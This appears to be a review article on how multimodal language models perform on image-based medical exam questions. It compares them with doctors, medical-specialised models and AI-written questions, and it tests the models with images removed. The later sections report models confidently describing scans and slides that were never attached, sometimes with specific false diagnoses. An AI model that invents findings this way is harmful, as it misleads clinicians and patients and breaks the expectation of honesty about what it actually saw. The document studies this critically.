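Larger tests show clearer differences between the models. For *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled 298 radiology questions, just over half from Chinese examinations for senior specialists and the rest from English teaching sources. In tests between December 2025 and January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 78.2%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro also came first on the Japanese board examination, so its lead among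 the models of late 2025 was probably real, although the in-training examination alone could not have shown it.

### Questions with and without images

The models in the in-training study averaged 91% on text-only items and 55% on items with images. In *Enhancing medical education with AI*, Bakhsh and Ageely (2026) found a similar difference. The seven models they tested between 23 August and 2 September 2025 averaged 95.2% on 60 text questions and 64.5% on 60 image questions. Claude 4 did best on both, with 98% and 75%. Two radiologists wrote the questions for the study at the level of fourth-year medical students, so the results are weak evidence of how models would do on specialty examinations. The radiologists did not try the questions on students first, so nobody knows whether the two sets were equally hard for people.

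DeepSeek-V3.1 tied for second place on the study's image questions with 67%, even though Huang and colleagues class the next version, V3.2, as text-only. If V3.1 could not interpret images either, it got two thirds of these questions right using only the question text and the four answer options.

The size of the gap varies a lot. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.0% on the text questions and 85.9% on the image questions in the Chinese and English set, a gap of 12 points compared with 31 on the in-training examination. In every one of these studies the text questions and the image questions were different questions. The gap therefore mixes difficulty in reading images with everything else that makes one group harder, and it would take scores from doctors on both groups to separate the two. (Removing the image from the same question is a cleaner test.)

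The gap also means that a total score depends on the mix of questions. About 40% of the items in the in-training study were text-only. If that share had been 90%, with the same accuracy on each type of question, Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 88%. At 10%, they would have scored about 67% and 52%. An exam made up mostly of text questions therefore raises scores and hides most of the difference between these two models. Only about one question in eight on the Spanish MIR has an image, and the text-only Qwen3-14B scored almost the same there as Gemma-3-27B, which accepts images.

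### Licensing examinations and pass marks

The highest scores on questions with images come from general licensing examinations. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested 51 models on 1,534 such questions from the Korean medical licensing examinations of 2012 to 2023. Gemini 3.0 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash both scored 96.9%, GPT-5 scored 93.9%, and the best openly available model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, scored 83.7%. The average over all models was 55.9%. Always choosing the most common answer letter would have scored 22.4%.

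Gemini 3 Pro got 97% of the image questions right in Korea, 85% on the Japanese radiology board and 64% on the American in-training examination. Sampling error cannot explain a range that wide, so a score means little without the name of the examination. The Korean questions are for new doctors rather than specialists and come with a detailed description of the patient, averaging about 50 words, and the older exam papers have been in circulation for years. The three teams also used different prompts and ways of accessing the model.

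Passing the Korean examination requires 60% overall and at least 40% in each session. When Choi and colleagues combined text and image questions and applied these rules, 15 of the 51 models passed the 2022 examination and 20 passed the 2023 one. Some models scored high enough overall but failed a 20-item session, which requires at least eight correct answers. A model that answers half of such items correctly in the long run would still get fewer than eight right about 13% of the time by chance.

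The Spanish examination ranks candidates, who then choose training posts in rank order, so it has no fixed standard of this sort for choosing a specialty. A correct answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one. With this scoring, Gemma-3-27B's answers to the 2023 examination correspond to a rank of about 1,628 among that year's candidates, at which 43 of the 45 specialties still had places. However, the real ranking also gives 10% weight to the academic record, which a model lacks.

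The Japan Radiological Society does not disclose its pass mark, so Miki and colleagues could only estimate it from the answers of people who had passed.

### Who the doctors are

Five newly certified radiologists provided the human comparison for the Japanese board exam. Three months after sitting the 2025 exam, they reconstructed their answers from memory and notes, and worked out again any answers they had forgotten. They scored between 65% and 83% on the 94 questions with images, with an average of 72%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%, answering five more questions correctly than the best radiologist. When the researchers ran the model five times and used its most frequent answer to each question, its score fell to 85% and its lead to two questions.

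All five volunteers had passed, so they were probably better than the average candidate, which makes the model's result more impressive. But five is a small sample, and three months gave them time both to forget and to look things up. The comparison is also weaker evidence of skill at reading images than it seems, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% on the same items without the images, higher than the average for radiologists who had seen them.

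Other studies take their human scores from earlier research or collect them from very few people. Huang and colleagues cite previously reported residents' results on the 2022 in-training examination. The review *Large Language Models in Spine Surgery* reports a test on orthopaedic in-training questions that used published averages for residents in their fifth year after medical school. In *Large language models in radiology exams*, the counts of right and wrong answers imply that 18 radiology residents took part, only three of them in their second year. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares models with one chief physician and one attending physician on prenatal diagnosis.

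| Questions | Human reference | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese radiology board 2025, 94 items with images | Five newly certified radiologists | 65–83% | Gemini 3 Pro 88%; GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 80% |
| US radiology in-training 2022, 106 items | Residents two and three years after medical school | 52.8% and 61.9% | Five models, 65.1–76.4% |
| US orthopaedic in-training 2023–24, 412 items | Residents five years after medical school | 74.2–75.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1%; GPT-5 76.0% |
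| Radiology questions, 100 items | Residents in years one, two and three | 58.7%, 66.0%, 75.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 90% |
| Prenatal diagnosis, 113 text-only items | One chief and one attending physician | 90.3% and 81.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 88.5% |

Most of these doctors are trainees. Residents in the second or third year after medical school, whom some models beat, would not be allowed to report scans unsupervised. The doctors' scores in the table rise with training, and the only chief physician did better than every model, though with one person that could easily be chance.

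Some of the leads are also within the margin of error. According to the review, both models outscored the orthopaedic residents, but GPT-5 was less than one point above the top of their range, and the margin of error on 412 items is about four points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead is more convincing. Both models did worse on questions with images. GPT-5 fell from 79.8% to 71.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 87.2% to 74.2%. Pokrywka and colleagues report that only GPT-5.6 beat an approximate human reference on the Polish board questions.

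Pathology has fewer results of this kind. In *Performance of multimodal large language models*, Lu, Cheng and Gopalan (2026) tested four models on 208 medical-school questions, nearly half of them on microscope slides of diseased tissue and the rest on radiology and anatomy. They removed the clinical context to make the models rely on the picture. ChatGPT-5.1 scored highest, at 75.5%. These questions test image reading more strictly than board questions do, but they were meant for students.

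### Medical models and general models

Models with extra medical training have so far mostly done worse on medical examinations than models without it. For *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 48,862 questions from Japan's licensing examinations for 11 health professions, from physicians to physical therapists. They tested 21 models on 12,484 recent questions, including 2,579 with images. The table gives some of the models' average scores across the 11 professions. B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

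| Model | Type | Text-only questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary, general | 95.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5 | Proprietary, general | 95.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5 VL 397B | Open, general | 86.5% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open, general | 84.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5 VL 9B | Open, general | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| Lingshu 32B | Medical | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 60.6% | 34.2% |
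| Hulu-Med 32B | Medical | 53.0% | 36.8% |

The best medical model, Lingshu 32B, did worse on text than a general model less than a third of its size, though slightly better on images. These averages weight every profession equally, and medical models weren't designed for most of them. But even on the physician questions with images, Lingshu 32B scored 68.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 93.7%. An image-removal test by Xun and colleagues also showed that the medical models gained little from the images.

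A medical model can score below current general models even if its medical training helped, because developers start from an existing general model and newer ones are usually available by the time they finish. A fairer comparison is with the model it was built from. On the Korean questions, Lingshu-32B scored 66.1% and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 63.0%. MedGemma-27B scored 56.8% and its base, Gemma-3-27B, scored 57.3%. A revised small version, MedGemma-1.5-4B, gained ten points over its base. The next-generation general Qwen model of the same size as Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 76.5%, so waiting for it would have raised the score more than medical training did in any of these pairs.

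In Spain, too, MedGemma-27B scored slightly below Gemma-3-27B. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that medical training had made MedGemma less overconfident, but its confidence was no better a guide to which of its answers were right.

*Sage-Med (2026)*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports the same pattern over a wider range of tasks. On 43 of 45 public benchmarks, 22 medical models averaged lower than 29 general ones. The laboratory's own medical model is a partial exception. It averaged 57.7% on private data from 14 hospitals and institutions, compared with 51.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2-Sol, on tasks such as classifying diseases and locating lesions. Other groups should repeat this comparison, because the laboratory both chose the tests and built the higher-scoring model. Still, specialised training may help more with reading images than with passing examinations,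 where general knowledge and reasoning already help a great deal.

### Models released since September 2026

No study appears to have reported how any model released since September 2026, such as GPT-6.2, scores on board questions with images. The newest models in the studies above are therefore mostly about a year old, and their scores are best read as a lower limit on what current models could reach.

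The closest substitute for board scores is two benchmarks in *Sage-Med* that test university-level knowledge with medical figures. GPT-6.2-Sol scored 86.2% on them and the older GPT-5.4 scored 67.1%, so board scores have probably risen too. Progress on other image tasks is less even. GPT-6.2-Sol scored only 40.0% on a benchmark about changes between successive chest X-rays. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine (2026)* reports that another new model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, scored 0.96 out of 1 for recognising which view a mammogram shows, but 0.73 for findings on chest X-rays and 0.65 for the position of lines and tubes.

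The newest models may be furthest behind people in pathology. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision (2026)*, GPT-6 Astra and five other models scored between 14.1 and 23.8 on microscopy and pathology tasks, compared with 57.1 for specialised models and 82.0 for humans. GPT-6 Astra could find and outline a cell nucleus on a slide but had much more trouble identifying its type.

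## Questions written by people and questions written by models

Doctors wrote most of the questions behind the scores above. Newer test sets for vision-language models often include questions written by other models, which can produce thousands in a day. *OmniBrainBench* (2026), a set of questions about brain images, includes some questions made from fixed templates and others written by a GPT model, along with their wrong answer options. Who writes the questions can affect how models compare. In neurosurgery, a specialised model matched GPT-4o on questions that GPT-4o had generated but scored 19 points lower than GPT-4o on questions written by people.

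### What a human author contributes

A doctor who writes a question can start with something candidates should be able to do, such as telling an epidural from a subdural haematoma, and then look for a scan that tests it. The doctor has probably watched trainees get this wrong and can turn their mistakes into distractors. Reviewers then check the question for ambiguity, and on a certifying board they can send it back. A model that generates questions from published material usually starts with an image published for another reason and writes a question to fit it.

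Questions written by people are not always good, though. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* reports that only 51% of human-written emergency medicine questions, and 38% of generated ones, reached a discrimination of 0.3, the level the study treats as optimal. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, the researchers dropped one of the 15 faculty-written questions because students who did well on the test were less likely to get it right.

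Human authors also give away answers. Given only the answer options from *PersianMedQA* (2025), without the questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview chose the correct answer 35.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even when the options contain no clues, listing them makes a question easier, and it may help models more than doctors. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* turned eight human-written SANS questions into conversations in which the doctor or model had to ask for information and then name the diagnosis without seeing any options. Ten residents got 70.0% right and GPT-4o got 28.3%. On the multiple-choice versions of the same questions, GPT-4o did about as well as the residents. Eight questions is a very small sample, and having to ask for information added difficulty beyond the missing options, but the gap is large.

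### How journal articles became 89,587 questions

Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of image-based questions written by people and by models, in *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*. The paper has since been retitled *CNS-Obsidian*, after the neurosurgical model it presents. They extracted 78,853 figures with captions from 23,984 articles in the three journals of the Congress of Neurological Surgeons, which also sells SANS. An image classifier, trained on 400 figures that people had labelled, removed flowcharts, survival curves and tables, and kept scans, microscopy, surgical photographs and anatomical drawings.

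GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote questions from this material. For each question, the model received a figure, its caption and the article passage that mentions the figure, along with four example questions drawn at random from a pool of ten. It then wrote a short case with five options, an answer key and an explanation. This produced 89,587 questions, which nobody checked individually.

Alyakin and colleagues illustrate the process with a public teaching case, an MRI of a 30-year-old woman whose cerebellum and brainstem have slipped down through the opening at the base of the skull. The generated stem describes all of this, in wording taken almost directly from the caption, and asks which operation would relieve the pressure. The correct answer is an operation that widens this opening. One distractor is removing a tumour, although nothing in the case suggests one. Someone who knows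 the condition can answer without looking at the scan. A board author would probably have left the finding out of the stem, because recognising it requires the image.

### What neurosurgeons thought of them

Alyakin and colleagues mixed 100 generated questions with 50 from SANS in mock examinations of 30 questions each. Residents and senior neurosurgeons guessed where each question came from and judged whether it was good enough for a board examination. Each question had two raters, and 72% of the SANS questions received a high-quality rating from both, compared with 25% of the generated questions.

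Of the generated questions, 54% misled at least one rater into thinking a person had written them, and 23% misled both. The abstract of the first version describes 54% of all 89,587 questions as indistinguishable from human-written ones. This overstates the result, partly because the raters saw only 100 of those questions. The two percentages also imply that, on average, a rater mistook a generated question for a human one about 38% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the raters could often tell the difference.

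Passing as human-written is also a poor test of a question's quality, since it can look authentic and still be useless. The raters complained mostly about the images. One question used a figure from a 1984 article on the theory of treating the spinal cord with radiofrequency, and a rater wrote "cat brain!?" on the form. But a question built on a figure from 1965 received high ratings, and both raters thought a person had written it. Unfortunately, the current version of the paper omits the ratings, which help explain the scores.

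### Generated questions in other specialties

Researchers in other specialties have mostly compared the two kinds of question by giving them to students and young doctors, who tend to find the generated ones easier. Interns and residents answered 78% of the generated emergency medicine questions correctly and 69% of the human-written ones. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* also found the generated questions significantly easier. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, students got 70% of the generated questions and 64% of the human-written ones right, a difference that could be due to chance. Difficulty hardly differed in anaesthesiology or in *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items*, which paired 24 questions by GPT-4o with 24 human-written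 ones on the same topics in radiology and related fields.

Most of these studies also found no significant difference in discrimination, but paediatrics is an exception. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* gave both kinds of question to 159 medical students, and discrimination averaged 0.29 for the human-written questions and 0.19 for the generated ones. More than half of the generated questions fell below 0.20, the study's threshold for an acceptable question, compared with about a quarter of the human-written ones. The studies that found no significant difference are small. The anaesthesiology comparison used 29 questions, too few to rule out a gap like the one in paediatrics.

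Expert selection probably accounts for part of the better results. In the imaging study, experts screened GPT-4o's candidate questions, and for two of the 24 topics they rejected both candidates and prompted the model again. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, reviewers kept 41.5% of 260 generated questions unchanged, edited 33.1% and discarded 25.4%. The neurosurgeons, by contrast, rated unfiltered output alongside SANS questions from a published collection. Some of the gap between 25% and 72% therefore reflects the lack of selection rather than whether a person or a model wrote the questions.

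The quality of model-written questions also depends on the model and the method. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, a systematic review, estimates with very low certainty that 73% of questions written by the early chatbots ChatGPT 3.5 and Bard were correct. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Multiple-Choice Questions for Ophthalmology Education*, experts gave GPT-4's questions median ratings close to those of human-written questions that had gone through several rounds of review. *Synthesizing High-Quality Visual Question Answering from Medical Documents with Generator-Verifier LMMs* (2025) describes a newer method for questions with images, in which one model writes the questions and another checks them. Experts accepted 14 of 15 questions that had passed the check and rejected one because the contrast of its brain scan was too poor.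 With a sample of 15, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

Generated questions that work well for students can still be unsuitable for testing models. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) showed this with questions about a fictional organ, the "Glianorex". A physician made up the basic facts, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded them into textbooks and wrote four-option questions about the organ. Two physicians rated a sample of 100 questions at 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7 for quality. They had not seen the textbooks, and each got 27% right, about what guessing would give. The language models, which had not seen the textbooks either, averaged 64%.

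The models must have found the answers through clues in the wording of the questions and options, which the two physicians neither used nor noticed when they judged the questions' quality. Griot and colleagues had no human-written questions about the Glianorex, so the experiment cannot show whether a human author would have left fewer clues. But it does show that expert approval is not enough to ensure that questions are free of them.

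### Level on one set, 19 points behind on the other

CNS-Obsidian is a 34-billion-parameter model. Its developers built it from LLaVA-Next, an open general-purpose model, and later tested it with neurosurgery residents in a randomized trial. They included the GPT-generated questions in its training but held back whole articles so that the test questions would come from material it had not seen. The table compares CNS-Obsidian with its base model and GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024.

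| Questions | Base model | CNS-Obsidian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,282 GPT-generated | 68.7% | 76.1% | 77.5% |
| 950 human-written, from SANS | 39.8% | 46.8% | 65.7% |

The supplement to the paper gives somewhat higher scores on the generated questions, 79.2% for CNS-Obsidian and 81.2% for GPT-4o. With either set of scores, the difference between the two models could be due to chance, unlike the difference on the SANS questions. GPT-4o had the caption and the article when it wrote the generated questions, and it missed about a fifth of them when it answered without either.

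Alyakin and colleagues think that GPT-4o probably did better on SANS because of contamination, meaning that SANS questions or close copies were in its training data. This is possible, since OpenAI does not disclose that data, but the paper offers no direct evidence. If GPT-4o was no better than CNS-Obsidian on unfamiliar questions and always right on those it had seen, it would have to have seen roughly 36% of the set, or some 340 questions, to reach 65.7% and account for the whole lead. SANS is a commercial product, so that many leaked questions would be surprising, though not impossible. A smaller leak could still explain part of the lead.

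The training of CNS-Obsidian may also have taught it how generated questions work rather than neurosurgery. Two studies provide good evidence that this happens. Griot and colleagues tested medical models on the Glianorex questions, where medical knowledge is no use, and the models did better than their base models in English but not in French. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that a text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions beat leading vision-language models on further questions from the same set.

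CNS-Obsidian shows signs of the same effect. On 1,239 questions generated by Claude, the base model scored 46.5%, and training on GPT-generated questions alone raised this to about 71%. CNS-Obsidian did better on these questions than both GPT-4o and Claude. When the developers added Claude-generated questions to the training, accuracy improved only on Claude-generated questions and not on the GPT-generated ones or on SANS. This counts against the explanation that the model simply learned facts from the journals used to generate both sets of questions, because extra knowledge of neurosurgery should have helped on all three.

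Still, familiarity with the style explains little of the contrast in the table. If it were the main reason, CNS-Obsidian should have gained far more over its base model on the generated questions than on SANS. It gained about 7 points on each, or 10 on the generated questions and 7 on SANS with the supplement's figures. Before this training, GPT-4o already led the base model by roughly 9 to 12 points on the generated questions and by 26 on SANS.

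The remaining possibility is that the human-written questions are harder. The base model scored 29 points lower on them, and GPT-4o also did worse on them, regardless of any it may have seen before. A weaker model can score about as well as a stronger one when questions are easy or their wording gives away the answer, but harder questions widen the gap. The neurosurgeons' low opinion of the generated questions fits this explanation, as does the fact that large general models also beat medical ones on human-written licensing questions in Japan. Difficulty is the most likely main reason for the contrast, but these scores cannot rule out that contamination added several points to GPT-4o's lead. Generated questions are also not always easy, since the base model scored almost as low on Claude's questions as on SANS.

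### A test that would separate the explanations

New questions could settle most of this. Neurosurgeons and GPT-4o would write questions in pairs, one each, about the same figures, which should be unpublished so that no model can have seen them. The two questions in a pair would address the same teaching point and have the same number of options, and the same reviewers would screen both. The base model, CNS-Obsidian, GPT-4o and a group of residents would then answer all the new questions and the old SANS questions.

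If GPT-4o's training data included many SANS questions, its 19-point lead over CNS-Obsidian would shrink on the new human-written questions, even if residents found them as hard as the old ones. With 400 new questions, the margin of error on that lead would be about seven points, so a large drop would be easy to see. If CNS-Obsidian had mainly learned the style of generated questions, it would beat its base model by more on GPT-4o's version of each pair than on the neurosurgeons' version. If people write harder questions than GPT-4o does, the residents would also do worse on the neurosurgeons' versions. All three effects could occur together, and the test would estimate each separately.

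## Whether a question needs its image and whether the model uses it

A question is image-dependent if nobody can answer it reliably without interpreting its image. Whether a particular model uses the image is a separate matter. The Polish head CT question does not need its scan, because its wording and options give away the answer, but a model might still recognise the haematoma on the scan. A model may also guess the answer to a question that does need its image. A correct answer scores the same in all these cases, so researchers change the questions and look at how the answers change.

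### Asking the same question twice

In an image-removal test, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without their images and compare the answers. Xun and colleagues ran the test on 20 models with the 2,579 image questions from their Japanese licensing examinations. For each model, a question has one of four outcomes. The table shows how often each outcome occurred for GPT-5 and gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to the 2021 physician examination.

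| Outcome | Symbol | GPT-5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image | *p*₁₁ | 53.2% | Asked what the columns of a chart for grading kidney disease measure, the model answers protein in the urine both times, which is textbook knowledge |
| Right only with the image | *p*₁₀ | 26.6% | Asked which hormone a line on a graph represents, the model recognises prolactin from its surges after birth, but without the graph it guesses another hormone |
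| Right only without the image | *p*₀₁ | 3.7% | Asked how to treat a vomiting baby, the model chooses correctly from the history, but with the X-ray it chooses emergency surgery |
| Wrong both times | *p*₀₀ | 16.6% | Asked which part of the heart looks abnormal on a CT, the model names the wrong chamber with the scan and a different wrong chamber without it |

Accuracy with images is *p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀, and accuracy without them is *p*₁₁ + *p*₀₁. The difference between the two is the net image effect:

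(*p*₁₁ + *p*₁₀) − (*p*₁₁ + *p*₀₁) = *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁.

Questions that the model gets right both with and without the image cancel out, so the net image effect is the share it gets right only with the image minus the share it gets right only without it. For GPT-5, this is 26.6 − 3.7, or 22.9 percentage points.

The net effect can be small even when images change many answers, because questions where the image helps cancel out questions where it hurts. The baby in the example was 25 days old and vomited two or three times a day, but she had gained about 30 grams a day and her other tests were normal. From this history alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro concluded that she had harmless reflux and chose to lay her on her right side, the answer in the key. When it also had the X-ray, it described a twisted bowel and got the question wrong. Hulu-Med 4B, a small medical model, had a net effect of only 0.3 points,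 although removing the images changed whether it was right on 16.3% of the questions.

Another way to express the result is the mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with images, for the same model and items. GPT-5 scored 56.8% without images and 79.7% with them, so its mirage score was 71%. A score of 100% means that the images made no difference on balance. The score can't normally fall to zero on multiple-choice questions, since a model that learns nothing from the text still gets some right by guessing. Subtracting the chance level *c* from both accuracies corrects for this:

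(accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*).

Refusals complicate both measures. GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions when their images were missing, and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%. Xun and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, which makes the images look more useful. When they told the two models to guess instead, both got about 25% of the refused questions right, close to chance, so the models had mostly refused questions they couldn't answer without the images. Scoring the refused questions at that accuracy lowers the net effect from 22.9 to 20.1 points for GPT-5 and from 23.1 to 18.1 for GPT-5 mini. Leaving them out lowers it further, to 17.0 and 12.2, but discards many of the questions that most need their images.

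### The Polish board questions

Pokrywka and colleagues graded each of their 286 image items by how much the image matters. In 15 items, the text is enough, and the image only illustrates or repeats it. In 131, the candidate needs to combine image and text. The other 140 are image-dominant, meaning the text gives instructions or names the type of image but contains no substantial information about the patient.

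Models answered each item with the options alone, with the options and the question text, with the options and the image, and with all three. When an image was missing, the prompt did not mention it. Nearly all the models lost more accuracy without the question text than without the image, and Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that models get more useful information from the text. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the question text also contains the task. Without that text, someone who sees a head CT and five statements about bleeding lacks both the patient's history and the instruction to find the false statement.

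The three grades are more informative. The table shows results from 2026 tests on the 140 image-dominant items. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and a chance level of 20%.

| Model | Without image | With image | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, reasoning on | 54.29% | 73.57% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, reasoning off | 42.86% | 72.14% | 59% | 44% |
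| Qwen3.5-397B | 45.00% | 52.14% | 86% | 78% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 36.43% | 47.14% | 77% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, reasoning on | 38.57% | 45.71% | 84% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Bielik-11B | 29.29% | 28.57% | 103% | 108% |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 got 76 of these items right without the image and 103 with it. Its mirage score is 54.29/73.57, or 74%. Subtracting 20 points for chance from both accuracies gives 34.29/53.57, so the model kept 64% of its above-chance accuracy without the image, even though the answers to these questions should come mainly from the image.

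On the other 146 items, GPT-5.6 scored 80.82% without the image and 84.25% with it, a gain of only five correct answers. The mirage score is 96%, or 95% after the correction for chance. Over all 286 items, the model scored 67.8% without images, above the 60% that candidates need on a whole paper.

GPT-5.6's score without images also suggests that experts can overestimate how much a question needs its image. The graders considered the text sufficient for only 15 of the 146 items, but the model answered 118 correctly without images. Even if those 118 included all 15 text-sufficient items, it must have correctly answered at least 103 of the 131 items (79%) graded as needing both image and text.

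A mirage score is hard to interpret unless you also know the model's accuracy with and without images. Reasoning helped GPT-5.6 mainly when the image was missing. On the image-dominant items, it added 16 correct answers without images but only two with them, so the model's higher mirage score with reasoning on doesn't mean it became worse at reading images. LLaVA-Bielik has the highest mirage score in the table because it did poorly in both settings and the images gave it no help.

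The human scores come from anonymous answer sheets published by the Polish examination centre. Matching the sheets to the questions was difficult because every examination has two versions with different numbering, and the centre releases only one. Pokrywka and colleagues compared the answer keys and kept an examination only if it included at least two of their questions and the keys matched for all of them. If the keys are spread evenly over the five letters, two would both match by chance about once in 25 times, so a few wrong matches may remain. The final sample has 6,614 answers to 252 image questions from 2,001 candidates. The candidates got 70.1% right, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 63.1% for the next-best model, Qwen3.5-397B.

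Most studies of text and image questions lack human scores for comparison. Here, the candidates got 69.8% of a set of text-only questions right, almost the same as on the image questions. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 86.7% on those text-only questions, nine points more than on the image questions. That gap can't be due to the image questions being harder for people. With reasoning off, the gap was only 2.4 points, again because reasoning had helped mostly with text.

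Every model also did worse on image-dominant items than on the others when it had the complete question. Pokrywka and colleagues take this as a further sign that models rely on text. But image-dominant items may also be harder for everyone, and the human reference can't be used to check this because it is not broken down by grade.

### Scans for physicians, charts for public health nurses

The effect of removing images varied widely among the Japanese examinations. Images raised the average accuracy of six proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 5.7 points on questions for physicians and 8.0 on those for dentists. The gains were 31.6 points for pharmacists, 35.3 for nurses and 39.8 for public health nurses. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of image used in each profession's questions. The table gives the six models' average accuracy by image type.

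| Main image type | Questions | Without images | With images | Net image effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical photographs | 693 | 55.1% | 62.7% | +7.6 |
| Charts, graphs and tables | 678 | 45.1% | 69.5% | +24.4 |
| Radiology | 482 | 68.1% | 77.3% | +9.2 |
| Diagrams | 333 | 42.1% | 62.1% | +20.0 |
| Chemical structures | 126 | 37.0% | 75.1% | +38.1 |
| Pathology and microscopy | 122 | 64.9% | 80.1% | +15.2 |
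| Waveforms | 99 | 62.3% | 74.6% | +12.3 |
| Endoscopy | 43 | 79.5% | 80.2% | +0.8 |

The image effect is largest for public health nurses, but 35 of their 36 image questions show a chart, graph or table. The effect therefore comes from reading data and is not evidence that these models can read scans. The questions for physicians mostly show scans and photographs, and their text usually describes the patient well enough for the models to answer without the image.

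The physicians' figure is also small because the six models already answered 81.8% of those questions correctly without images, which left little room for improvement. Images raised their accuracy to 87.5%. For public health nurses, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 72.2%. As a share of the questions that the models got wrong without images, the net improvement was 31% for physicians and 59% for public health nurses. This is less than a twofold difference, compared with a sevenfold difference in percentage points.

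The 39.8-point figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 36 questions. The standard error of a net image effect for one model on *n* questions is √((*p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁ − (*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁)²)/*n*). A model with the average shares for public health nurses, about 42% right only with the image and 2% right only without it, would have a margin of error of about 17 points. For the 568 physician questions, the margin would be about three points. Sampling error cannot explain the difference between the two professions, but it makes the exact ratio unreliable.

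The eight medical models gained much less from images, with net effects between −1.0 and +7.5 points across all professions. They might not have used the images, or they might have misread them so often that the gains and losses cancelled out. Xun and colleagues tried to decide between these explanations with 185 multiple-choice questions whose answer options are images, so a model has to use the images to score above chance (20.4%). Proprietary models averaged 58.6%, open general models 43.8% and medical models 19.8%.

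Xun and colleagues' conclusion that the medical models did not read the images at all is too strong for some of them. Lingshu 32B got 13.8% of all the image questions (about 356) right only with the image and 6.3% (about 162) right only without it. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the images must have helped it somehow. Choosing among several small pictures may be harder than using a single one, and some of the medical models also gave answers in the wrong format.

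The paper also reports that no model beat chance on 52 pharmacy questions with chemical structures as options. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reportedly scored 9.6%, which would be 47 errors. But in the main results, the same model made only about 30 errors on all 430 pharmacist questions with images, so the chemical-structure result is best disregarded.

### Descriptions of images that nobody attached

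Models sometimes describe an image that doesn't exist, without any sign of doubt. *MIRAGE* calls such an answer a "mirage". The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as which fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them to models without any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in such tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

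These descriptions can be very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke in the left half of the brain on an MRI scan that did not exist. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times about each of several types of missing image, including skin photographs and electrocardiograms, and it diagnosed disease much more often than it called the image normal. A failed upload in a hospital could therefore produce a false diagnosis instead of an error message. In an examination, a detailed description of the image findings does not show that the model used the image. Someone has to check the description against the image, as the radiologists did with the Japanese board questions.

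*MIRAGE* also introduced the mirage score, the percentage of its accuracy that a model keeps when the images are missing. Four leading models of late 2025 had average scores of 70% to 80% across six benchmarks. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. Guessing accounts for part of this. For example, the researchers used 430 yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks. A model that gets 75% of such questions right with images would get about 50% right by guessing at random without them, which is a mirage score of 67%.

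The paper also states that accuracy without images was always greater than what the images added, but its counts elsewhere for Gemini 3 Pro do not fit this, perhaps because they come from a separate run. Without images, the model correctly answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) and 758 of 2,000 expert-level medical questions (38%). With images, it scored 69% and 78%. These figures give mirage scores of 47% and 49%, whereas the paper's statement implies scores above 50%. GPT-5.1's counts on the same two sets give 71% and 67%, much closer to the reported average.

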